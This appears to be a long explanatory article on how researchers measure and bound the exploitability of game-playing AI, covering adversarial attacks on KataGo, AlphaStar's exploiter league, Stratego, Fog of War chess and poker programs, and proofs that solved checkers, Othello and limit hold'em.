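Some evidence suggests that defences make attacks harder. The original attacker reached a 65% win rate against the patched 2022 network after 750 GPU-days from a random start. Against the May 2023 network, an attacker that had already learned the cyclic attack needed another 1,155 GPU-days to reach 47%. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more defensive training could make attacks on KataGo require an impractical amount of compute. The next year's results are evidence against a steady trend, because an attacker needed 293 additional GPU-days to beat a network that had received this training for more than three times as long.

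Defending against a known attack also takes relatively little compute. In the arms race, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a faster way of finding attacks could produce enough of them to train the weakness away. This depends on whether the network generalizes from the examples, and so far it seems to have learned only about particular kinds of ring. The attacks in different rounds varied in the size and shape of the group inside the ring. A human who could stop one would almost certainly be able to stop the others, but the defenders kept losing to new variants.

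More search helps, but not enough. The two outside attackers won at most 5% of their games once the arms-race defender used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues also took ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits and gave it 500,000, and it found a winning move in eight. But attackers can adapt to more search. After training against opponents that searched more, the original attacker set deeper traps, in which KataGo's decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion visits per position. Even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

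A stalled attack is hard to interpret because it might still succeed with more training. The original attacker made little progress against high-search opponents for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that worked. One of the outside attackers had also stopped improving by the time its training ended, and Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether it had reached its limit or would have made a similar jump with more training.

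The weakness may also be specific to one family of programs. Every vulnerable program whose design is public learned through AlphaZero-style self-play, and the transformer experiment makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. Their transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it trained and grew stronger. They don't rule out that a much deeper network would do better, or that the problem affects deep learning more generally.

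The newest network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, and these experiments don't show how exploitable those networks are. The researchers also didn't test programs trained by other methods, such as learning against a varied population of opponents, which they consider promising.

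## What do developers of StarCraft, Stratego and poker agents report in place of a bound?

DeepMind's AlphaStar, introduced in 2019, learned StarCraft II by playing against varied opponents, including programs trained only to beat it. Its developers therefore collected more evidence about its weaknesses than a record of wins could give. Neither this evidence nor the evidence for later Stratego, Fog of War chess and poker programs provides an upper bound on exploitability, but some of it is much more informative than the rest.

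### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only what is near their own units. At each step, a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why ordinary self-play works badly here. A program can learn strategy B to beat its old strategy A, then C to beat B, and then return to A because A beats C. To prevent this, they trained agents in a league that kept frozen copies from throughout training, so that new agents had to keep beating old ones. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

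Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's races, and DeepMind later tested these three against people. They played at least 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against frozen players, choosing difficult opponents more often. An opponent that the agent beat with probability x got a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats 50% of the time would come up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. This weighting pushes the agent to improve its worst results instead of its average.

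Another three agents, called main exploiters, trained against the main agents. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its training time limit, a frozen copy of it joined the league and the exploiter started again from a network that imitated human players. The other six agents, called league exploiters, looked for strategies that would beat every player in the league.

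The exploiters kept finding specialised strategies that beat some players and lost to others. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. Around 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and only around 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The main exploiters also did worse as training went on, which the researchers interpret as the main agents becoming more robust. But each exploiter trained for a limited time before restarting, so the remaining weaknesses may only have taken longer to find, as happened with one of the Go attackers.

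### Measuring against a population

To compare versions of the league, the researchers measured relative population performance. They first tabulated the win rate of every agent in league A against every agent in league B. They then treated the choice of which agent to send as a move in a much smaller game, whose equilibrium a computer can find exactly. League A's relative population performance is its expected win rate at that equilibrium. It was 6% for a league of main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

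Vinyals and colleagues say that this measures exploitability, which is true in a restricted sense. As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium limits what any mixture of the listed opponents can win, apart from errors in the estimated win rates. But the table includes only agents already trained, and a new strategy could beat them all. The measure also rates the best mixture of agents in a league, while a human opponent on a given day faces just one of them.

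A second measure is an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. It was 46% for ordinary self-play and about 70% for three methods that also practised against old versions. This weakness was not apparent from the Elo ratings, which summarise overall results and were 1,519 for self-play and 1,540 for the best of the other methods. A win rate of 46% also gives a lower bound of 0.08 on exploitability, on the same scale as the Go results.

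The main agents also faced 17 strategies that the researchers had chosen by hand and trained outside the league, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents' results against these strategies improved during training, which is better evidence than results against past versions because they had not practised against these opponents. But all 17 were strategies that people already considered interesting, and a similar list for Go in 2021 would probably not have included the cyclic attack.

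### Results against people

AlphaStar's final test was on Battle.net, the official service that matches StarCraft players with opponents of similar strength. All three main agents reached Grandmaster, the top league.

Most of the later programs play board games with hidden information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, sees the type of an enemy piece only when two pieces fight, and wins by capturing the enemy flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stronger program, Ataraxos, which cost less than $8,000 to train. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information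 games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) introduced Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online real-time strategy game.

| Program | Human opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Battle.net players | 90 | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
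| DeepNash | Players on the Gravon website | 50 | 42 wins |
| DeepNash | Players at the 2023 World Championship | 28 | 19 wins, 9 losses |
| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 20 | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| Ataraxos | Players at the 2025 World Championship | 40 | 38 wins, 2 losses |
| Obscuro | Chess.com players of varying strength | 100 | 97 wins, 3 losses |
| Obscuro | Top-ranked Fog of War player | 20 | 16 wins, 4 losses |
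| Generals.io agent | One of the two strongest players | 256 | 189 wins, 67 losses |
| Generals.io agent | The other | 50 | 32 wins, 18 losses |

These matches test strength, and they give little evidence about exploitability unless the human had a reason and an opportunity to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar's opponents didn't know which account it was using, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. DeepNash's opponents on Gravon also didn't know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed and they could safely repeat an attack. Sokota and colleagues add that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash did worse at the 2023 World Championship, where it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

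The match between Ataraxos and Niemeijer came much closer to a test of exploitability. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it between games, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, but he won only once. Obscuro's opponent had one night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten. Failed attacks by well-informed experts are better evidence than the same score against players unfamiliar with the program. But 20 games is not many, and professionals studied KataGo for years without finding its weakness.

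Good play in Stratego and Fog of War chess, unlike in Go, requires randomness. Even an optimal strategy loses some games, so the few human wins don't prove that the programs are imperfect. The player who lost 189–67 to the Generals.io agent won about a quarter of his games, which is compatible with the agent having no weaknesses.

Results against other programs can be even less informative. DeepNash won over 97% of its games against eight older Stratego programs. Ataraxos played five of the same programs and won between 97 and 99 of 100 games against each. The two look almost equally strong by this measure, but their results against human champions differed greatly. Sokota and colleagues conclude that these older programs are now useful only as a sanity check.

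Choosing changes by win rate can favour ones that might make a program more exploitable. Obscuro's search produces a probability for each move, but the program then considers at most the three most likely and often plays one without randomising. Over 1,000 games, it scored 70.2% against a version that randomised more freely, but that version was not trying to predict Obscuro's moves. Zhang and Sandholm warn that an opponent who knows a non-random strategy can easily exploit it. They restrict the randomness only when the search indicates that randomising might be unsafe or when there are more than three candidate moves, and they acknowledge that the search is not always sound in theory.

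### The theorem behind DeepNash

Perolat and colleagues also had a theoretical argument for DeepNash's robustness. They trained it with an algorithm called Regularised Nash Dynamics, which changes the rewards so that self-play settles down instead of circling around an equilibrium. Each player has a reference strategy. If a player chooses action a with probability π(a), and the reference strategy chooses it with probability π_ref(a), the player's reward for that action falls by

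η × log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

and the opponent's reward rises by the same amount. The number η controls the strength of the adjustment. In this modified game, the learning process converges to a single pair of strategies, which become the new reference strategies. Repeating the procedure gives a sequence of pairs that converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The researchers illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Both players start by showing heads 99.9% of the time. After one round of the procedure with η = 0.2, the first player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3%. A win scores one point and a loss minus one, so a best response wins 0.792 points on average against the first player and 0.474 against the second. Exploitability averaged over the two players therefore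 falls from 0.998 to 0.633. Further rounds bring both players closer to the optimal 50%.

Nobody can repeat that calculation in Stratego, where Perolat and colleagues say that even estimating a best response is intractable. DeepNash also departs from the theorem by representing its strategy with a neural network, moving to a new reference strategy after a fixed number of learning steps even if the process has not fully converged, and removing unlikely moves and obvious mistakes afterwards. The researchers write that it converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. This would give an upper bound if anyone knew the value of ε in Stratego, but without that value it sets no limit on exploitability, because every strategy meets the definition if ε is large enough.

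### Losing to a near-perfect poker player

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes GTO Wizard AI, a poker training company's program, as having close to zero exploitability, but gives no measurement. The main evidence is a 2022 match in which it beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or 194 ± 41 mbb/h, over 150,000 hands. Supremus had already beaten Slumbot by a similar margin. The margin is too large to attribute to chance, but it is a lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability, not an upper bound on GTO Wizard AI's.

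The company now lets researchers test their own agents against the program, using AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. Provost and colleagues point out that these matches detect only one kind of mistake, which is choosing an action that an optimal strategy would never choose and that loses against perfect play. The matches would not reveal the flaw in the 40% rock agent, which chooses the right actions with the wrong probabilities.

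The language model GPT-5.3, playing 5,000 hands without special poker software, lost 160 ± 30 mbb/h, and an agent in *PokerSkill* (2026) that combined GPT-5.5 with written poker advice lost 57 ± 21. Both lost less than Slumbot, which lost 194, although the matches were separate and the difference between GPT-5.3 and Slumbot is within the margin of error. But Provost and colleagues think that language models are probably highly exploitable because they randomise too little. For instance, when GPT-5.3 reraises in the first betting round, an observant opponent can tell that it holds one of the best hands.

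Slumbot is also far more exploitable than its loss to GTO Wizard AI suggests. Milec and colleagues' attacker played a recent version of Slumbot and won about nine times as much as GTO Wizard AI had.

### Borrowing a number from a smaller game

When researchers can't compute exploitability in a large game, they often compute it in a small one and report it beside their results in the large one, as Li and colleagues did. AlphaStar is a less obvious example of this. Its league measures come from shorter training runs on one map with one race, while its Battle.net ratings are for the fully trained agents.

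Low exploitability in the small game is evidence about the large one only if the developer uses the same method in both, including any step that changes the final moves, such as Obscuro's limit on randomness. The small game also has to allow the same kinds of mistake. A very small Go board, for example, has no room for the large rings of stones that KataGo misjudges.

Training also has to work equally well when it covers only a tiny part of the game. In a small game, a program can practise every decision many times. Stratego has more than 10³³ starting arrangements for each player, and Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, so its training included at most 326 million arrangements. It has to generalise to the rest, and a small game doesn't test this ability.

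Errors can also add up over a longer game, so play that looks nearly optimal in a short game could be seriously exploitable in a long one. If an agent's mistakes lose it at most 0.001 points per decision against a best response, it loses at most 0.003 points over three decisions but could lose 0.3 over 300, which is a realistic length for Stratego.

A developer could strengthen the inference from small games to large ones by calculating exploitability in a series of games of increasing size. If it stayed low as the games grew, that would be some reason to expect it to stay low in the next size up. But the series can only include games small enough for a computer to find an exact best response, and Stratego is vastly larger. High exploitability in a small game is stronger evidence about larger games than low exploitability is, because a method that leaves large weaknesses in a game it can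 practise completely is unlikely to avoid them in a game too large for that.

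## Why is a complete proof out of reach in most large games?

The most direct way to prove an upper bound on exploitability is to calculate an exact best response. The textbook method visits every state of the game once. Johanson and colleagues put the size of two-player limit Texas hold'em at 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, which would take ten years to visit at three billion states a second. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) later gave a count of 3.16 × 10¹⁷, which would still take more than three years at that rate.

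In 2011, Johanson and colleagues found a way to get the same answer in about a day. Nobody has managed anything similar for no-limit hold'em, Go or StarCraft.

### Four ways to save work

At each possible ending of a hand, the calculation needs the probability that the agent would get there with each pair of cards it might hold. These probabilities depend on the agent's strategy and the public actions, but not on the responding player's cards, except that the two players can't hold the same card. The textbook method still looks them up again for each pair the responding player might hold, up to 1,326 times.

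The faster method moves through public states instead. A public state is everything both players know at a point in the game, which in poker means the public cards and the bets. The method passes a list of the agent's probabilities down the tree and returns a list of values, one for each hand the responding player could hold. Where that player acts, it picks the best action for each hand separately. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

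The next speedup comes at the showdown. Once five public cards are on the table, 47 cards remain, and each player could hold any of 1,081 two-card hands. Comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million steps. A faster method sorts the hands by strength and works up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the agent holds something weaker or stronger. Two players cannot hold the same card, so for each hand the method subtracts the probability of the agent's hands that contain its first card and of those that contain its second. This subtracts the hand with both cards twice, so the method adds it back once. The result is identical to comparing every hand with every other, and in practice the evaluation ran 7.7 times faster.

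Many deals also differ only in their suits. A two of hearts is worth as much as a two of spades until other cards make one suit more useful. The method examines one deal from each equivalent group and multiplies the result by the size of the group, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the agent plays all the deals in a group the same way.

Finally, the work can run on many processors at once. Seven betting sequences lead to the second round, and there are 1,755 essentially different sets of three public cards, so the rest of the game splits into 12,285 independent parts for each seat, or 24,570 in total. Each part took about 4.5 minutes. The whole calculation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

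These steps cover every option the opponent has and only avoid repeating calculations that would give the same result. The answer is therefore the agent's exact exploitability, apart from rounding error.

### The bots of 2010

Johanson and colleagues used the method on programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with help from the programs' developers. This produced the first exact results for serious limit hold'em bots. The table lists these results in mbb/h, along with each program's result against Rockhopper, which won the competition's knockout-style event.

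| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (knockout version) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (total winnings version) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat the first version of Hyperborean. Their match gives a lower bound of about 3 on Hyperborean's exploitability and no information about Rockhopper's. Hyperborean's true exploitability is 135 and Rockhopper's is 300, so the winner was more than twice as exploitable as the loser.

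PULPO won the event for total winnings despite an exploitability of 399 mbb/h. Its developers had accepted higher exploitability in return for larger wins against weak opponents. Polaris, which narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, switched between five strategies, each exploitable for between 227 and 264 mbb/h. All these figures are well above the 50 mbb/h that professionals consider a sizeable win rate.

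Tournament results and exploitability sometimes agree. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports a second round of tests on programs from 2012. The limit version of Slumbot won both events that year and was also the least exploitable of the four programs tested, with an exploitability of 91. Littlerock's exploitability had fallen from 422 to 324. Exact calculations also let researchers study how the detail of a bot's simplified model affects its worst case, and later certify Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em.

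### Smaller games, exact answers

Few researchers calculate exact exploitability even where they could, because the code is hard to write efficiently. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) provides programs that do it for five games with between 236 million and 29 billion states. One is a version of Liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

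Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare seven training algorithms over 7,000 runs. Regularised Nash Dynamics, the algorithm behind DeepNash, usually ended up more exploitable than simpler methods that many researchers had dismissed as unsuitable for games with hidden information. The runs were short, and the team warns that longer training or different settings might change the ranking.

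If the agent is a neural network, someone has to run it at every information set before the calculation can start. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this for the small games in its experiments. For larger games, researchers usually train an attacker instead, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability. *NashPG* (2025) uses exact calculations for four small games and a trained attacker where the tree is too large.

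### How big is no-limit hold'em?

The version of no-limit hold'em played in the competition since 2010 has 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ states. Merging equivalent suits leaves 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with 1.4 × 10¹³ in limit hold'em. If the accelerated method's running time grew in proportion to the number of decision points, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁴⁶ years of processor time. Even storing a strategy as a table would take 8.3 × 10¹⁶⁰ numbers, one for each action at each decision point.

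Most of this size comes from the choice of bets. The competition's 2009 game had blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400, while the later game has blinds of $50 and $100 and stacks of $20,000. Both give each player 200 big blinds and allow any whole-dollar bet above a minimum, but the later game has far more possible bet sizes, which makes it about 5 × 10¹¹³ times larger.

Johanson points out that a player probably gains little by distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stacks are $20,000. That is a reason to ignore most of the game tree when choosing good moves. But an upper bound has to cover every bet size, either by checking it or through an argument that rules out a large loss, because the agent might respond badly to one of them. For example, Full Cards had no strategy for some of the bets that local best response used, and it responded badly to them.

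Johanson counted the states of this game in less than two days, but computing a best response in it is still infeasible. His program could group all betting histories that left the players with the same legal bets, because those histories have the same number of continuations. A best-response calculation cannot group them this way, because the agent may respond differently after each history and its earlier bets give different information about its cards.

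### Agents that are slow to answer

A smaller tree doesn't help much if the agent takes a long time to compute each answer. The 2010 bots stored their strategies in advance, so looking up a probability was quick, but programs like DeepStack compute their strategy again at each decision.

Limit hold'em has roughly 14 billion public states where a player has to act, after merging states that differ only by a swap of suits. If an agent needed one second in each state to work out what it would do with every possible hand, a single machine would take more than 400 years to cover them all. Thousands of machines could bring this down to weeks, but an agent that needs a minute per state would require 60 times as many machines to finish in the same time. If the agent's search uses random samples, its probabilities may also change each time it runs, and a tester would have to account for that variation.

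When Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero, their attacker planned its moves using AlphaZero's network without the search. This shortcut is valid for a lower bound but not for an upper bound, because an exact best response to the network alone measures only that network's exploitability. The network with search is a different agent, which might be more or less exploitable.

A complete proof is further out of reach in StarCraft. A player has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so the first two decisions alone allow about 10⁵² sequences, more than the number of states in the 2009 version of no-limit hold'em. The game is also run by a simulator, which takes the players' commands and calculates what happens next. This is enough for an attacker, who only needs to play, but calculating a best response also requires knowing which situations look the same to each player and how likely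 each one is. The simulator doesn't list these situations, so a tester would have to build the list by running the game forward from every possible choice.

### Proving a win in Go

Chess and Go have no hidden information, so a proof can be much smaller than the full game tree. To prove that a Go program always wins with a certain colour, a proof needs only one reply for the program in each position, but it must cover every legal move by the opponent. These moves form a proof tree, in which every path must end in a win for the program. For a deterministic program, one such tree is enough to show that its exploitability is zero.

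If each player has 10 legal moves on every turn and the game lasts six turns, the full tree has 10⁶, or a million, endings. The proof tree branches only on the opponent's three turns, so it has 10³, or 1,000, endings. In general, a game with b moves per turn and d turns has bᵈ endings, and its proof tree has about b^(d/2), the square root of that number. A program searching for a proof can examine this few endings only if the first reply it tries is a winning one each time. Otherwise, it has to examine more of the tree.

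The saving is smaller in poker because a good strategy often randomizes among several actions. A best-response calculation can skip actions that the agent never takes, but it has to follow all the others. It also cannot evaluate them separately, because the value of a bet depends on how often the agent makes the same bet with other hands.

A common estimate for Go is 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, which gives a tree with about 10³⁶⁰ endings, the square root of which is 10¹⁸⁰. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the board has only about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so a proof that treated each position once would be smaller. Even under the optimistic assumption that it needed only the square root of that number, it would contain 10⁸⁵ positions, and checking them at three billion a second would take about 10⁶⁸ years. Researchers have completed a proof of this type for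 checkers, which has about 10²⁰ positions.

### What complexity theory proves about Go

Size is the main obstacle in all these games. If the players remember what they have seen, a two-player zero-sum game can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its tree, and computing a best response takes one pass through the tree. But a page of rules can describe a tree with 10³⁶⁰ endings. Complexity theorists study whether a cleverer method could work from the rules without going through the tree.

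Researchers study generalized Go, which uses boards of every size n × n. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete under the basic rule against immediate repetition. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the size of the input. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and that every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Some problems in EXPTIME provably take longer than any polynomial, so no algorithm can decide every Go position on every board size in time bounded by a fixed power of n. Unlike many results about hard problems, this doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

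However, Robson's theorem implies nothing about how long a proof for the 19 × 19 board has to be, because it only describes how the work grows as boards get larger. The 19 × 19 board has finitely many positions, so in principle a program could contain a table of all the answers. A clever argument might also settle the game without examining most of the tree. Nobody has found one, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

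The theorem also doesn't show that the opening position is hard. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, deciding an arbitrary position is also believed to take more than polynomial time. Yet Nash gave a short proof that the first player can force a win from an empty board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. The proof doesn't provide a winning strategy, so it couldn't be used to certify an agent. Robson's proof also doesn't cover rules that forbid repeating any earlier position, which many computer Go programs play under.

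The theorem is also about perfect play, not the particular agent that a certificate covers. Suppose an agent is deterministic, answers quickly and plays games of limited length. If it has a weakness, the record of one lost game is a short proof that anyone can replay. Nobody knows a general way to prove the absence of a weakness as briefly, and most complexity theorists suspect that none exists.

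Some agents have short proofs that they cannot lose. In one game, two players take turns placing identical coins on a round table without overlap, and the first player unable to place a coin loses. An agent that moves first, starts in the exact centre, and then always plays directly opposite its opponent's last coin cannot lose, because whenever the opponent finds a free space, the space opposite is free too. This proof covers every possible opponent, but it relies on a simple rule that describes all of the agent's moves, and nobody has found such a rule for KataGo.

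## Which games have been solved closely enough to certify an agent?

Checkers, Othello and limit Texas hold'em have no rule for perfect play as simple as the one in the coin game, so researchers used large computations. For checkers and limit hold'em, these produced programs with proven upper bounds on their exploitability. The Othello result would be just as good if correct, but it has had much less independent checking.

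### What it means to solve a game

In his 1994 thesis, Victor Allis distinguished three kinds of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result of perfect play from the starting position. It is weakly solved if someone also has a strategy for each player that achieves this result with a reasonable amount of computing. It is strongly solved if someone has such a strategy for every legal position.

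An ultra-weak solution, such as Nash's proof for Hex, cannot certify an agent because it doesn't provide a strategy. A weak solution certifies that a program playing the solution's strategy has zero exploitability. It doesn't certify other programs, because their moves may lead to positions that the solution leaves out.

Weak and strong solutions both have an exploitability of zero, but a strong solution also plays perfectly after a mistake, whereas a weak one may only draw against an opponent who blunders. In games without hidden information, a tester can also use a strong solution to check other programs. A program's exploitability is zero if no opponent can steer it into making a move that lowers the value of its position.

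In poker, the value of a position in the middle of a hand depends on how the players would have reached it with each possible pair of cards. Bowling, Burch and colleagues therefore point out in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that "strongly solved" has no clear meaning in poker.

### Checkers from both ends

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They had worked on it on and off since 1989, both backward from the end of the game and forward from the beginning.

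The team that solved checkers worked backwards, first finding the result of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on. Each position's result follows from the results of the positions that can come after it. They did this for all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and most games soon reach a position in the database.

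Working forwards, a program called the manager kept track of the unfinished proof and chose the next position to examine, favouring those that seemed to need the least work. Other programs then tried to solve that position, and returned an estimate of who was ahead if they failed. The manager first completed a rough proof by treating any estimate above a certain threshold as a win. It then kept raising the threshold and filling in the gaps until the proof no longer relied on estimates.

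The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. For one of Black's seven possible first moves, the researchers examined all seven White replies and showed that Black could always get at least a draw. For each of the other six, they needed only one White reply that stopped Black from winning.

The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions. Storing every line of the proof would have taken tens of terabytes, so the team kept only the top of the tree, about 10⁷ positions. For a line that continues below that, the program searches again, which takes about two minutes. A reader must therefore repeat most of the computation to check the whole proof.

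### Othello and its doubters

Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) reports that it is also a draw with perfect play. He relied on Edax, a strong Othello program that can calculate the exact value of a position once few enough squares are empty.

The game starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 different positions that can arise with 50 squares empty and had Edax estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. To check these predictions, he broke the positions down into ones with 36 empty squares, which Edax solved by searching to the end of the game. If a result differed from its prediction, his program worked out which extra positions it needed to solve, and repeated this until it needed no more. A wrong prediction could therefore add computing time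 but not make the proof incorrect.

This required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched roughly a billion positions to solve each one. At the speed Takizawa reports, searching all 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

Takizawa's perfect player looks up its moves in a table until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax. He acknowledges that this barely counts as a weak solution, because Edax still needs a lot of computation for some positions. The player also isn't guaranteed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. He proposed the term "semi-strong" for a solution with that guarantee, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) provides one for Othello on a 6 × 6 board.

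A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2023) noted that nobody had refereed or independently verified the Othello result. *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, repeats this caution. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), posted on a chess programming forum under the name abulmo2, Edax's author examined Takizawa's changes to the program and approved them. This review is useful, but it did not repeat the computation. Takizawa published his code and raw results, so others can repeat any part of it.

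### Could one error overturn a proof?

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and others independently verified some of the computations. Schaeffer's team also argues that a wrong value for one position 40 moves into the game would have a vanishingly small chance of changing the final result. Takizawa makes a similar argument and adds that most of his computers had memory that detects and corrects errors.

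In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) tested this idea on small Go boards. They deliberately made their solver accept 90,883 wrong results over about 23,000 runs, and only one of these errors changed a final answer. This supports the argument as it applies to isolated errors, such as memory faults. A bug in Edax would be more worrying because it could affect many positions in the same way.

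No larger game appears to have been solved since Othello. Kharma and Schintke solved Go boards with up to 30 points, such as 5 × 6, and estimate that 6 × 6 would take at least about 50 days on one of their 192-thread machines. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) covers a game much smaller than checkers. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a one-player puzzle, which has no opponent to exploit a mistake.

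Kharma and Schintke released their solver and the commands for every run, but they say their proofs are not certificates that an outsider can check separately. A sceptic has to repeat the computation, as with most of the checkers proof.

### How regret leads to an optimal strategy

Two-player limit hold'em has fewer states than checkers, but hidden information makes it harder to solve. Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved it. Their program, Cepheus, learned its strategy with a new version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

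In each round of self-play, the program calculates how much better or worse each action at every information set would have done than the mixture it used. It weights each difference by the probability that the opponent and the cards would lead to that point if the player were trying to get there, then adds it to a running total for that action, called the action's regret. In the next round, the program ignores actions with negative regret and chooses the others in proportion to their regret. For example, if the totals are +3 for raising, +1 for calling and −4 for folding, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds.

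A player's overall regret is the extra amount they could have won by using the best single strategy in every round. It can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so reducing those regrets lowers the upper bound on overall regret.

Low regret for both players implies low exploitability. Suppose player 1 won u per round on average, and each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no single strategy would have won player 1 more than u + ε against the strategies player 2 used. Facing those strategies one after another gives the same average result as facing their average, so nobody can win more than u + ε against player 2's average strategy. By the same reasoning, nobody can win more than −u + ε against player 1's average strategy. The two best responses together win at most 2ε, and half of that is the exploitability:

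ε(average strategy) ≤ [(u + ε) + (−u + ε)] / 2 = ε

Cepheus used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero after every round. In the example above, suppose folding starts to do better than the current mixture by 1 each round. Ordinary CFR takes five rounds to raise the regret for folding from −4 to +1, and the program doesn't start folding until then. With CFR+, the regret is at 0 instead of −4, so the program starts folding after one round. CFR+ also updates the two players in turn, goes through the whole game every round instead of sampling parts of it, and gives later rounds more weight in the average.

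In *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, Tammelin, Burch and colleagues compared CFR and CFR+ in a version of matching pennies with uneven payoffs. CFR took 3,539 rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.001, while CFR+ took 343.

### Why the team measured the result

Tammelin and colleagues also proved that CFR+ works. After T rounds, neither player can gain more than

2 × N × L × √k / √T

by abandoning the average strategy. Here N is the number of information sets, L is the largest difference between two possible results, and k is the largest number of actions at any decision.

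Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after merging equivalent suits, and at most three actions at each. A player can win or lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, so L is 48. Cepheus trained for 1,579 rounds. With these numbers, the formula gives an upper bound of about 6 × 10¹³ big blinds per hand on what a player can gain, trillions of times the most anyone can lose. Lowering this bound to 1 mbb/h would take about 5 × 10³⁶ rounds.

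The theorem also doesn't apply to the strategy that Cepheus plays. It covers the average strategy over all rounds, but Cepheus plays the strategy from the final round. The team chose that one because they had noticed that the latest strategy's exploitability also tended towards zero, though nobody had proved that it must. They also computed an average strategy, but discarded it after measuring that it was more exploitable.

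Bowling and colleagues therefore used Johanson and colleagues' accelerated best-response method. This method gives an upper bound on exploitability however the strategy was produced, so the bound didn't depend on a proof that CFR+ works, which the team published only later. The bound does depend on the best-response program, which they tested on small games and checked against independent calculations for simple hold'em strategies.

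### Cepheus in numbers

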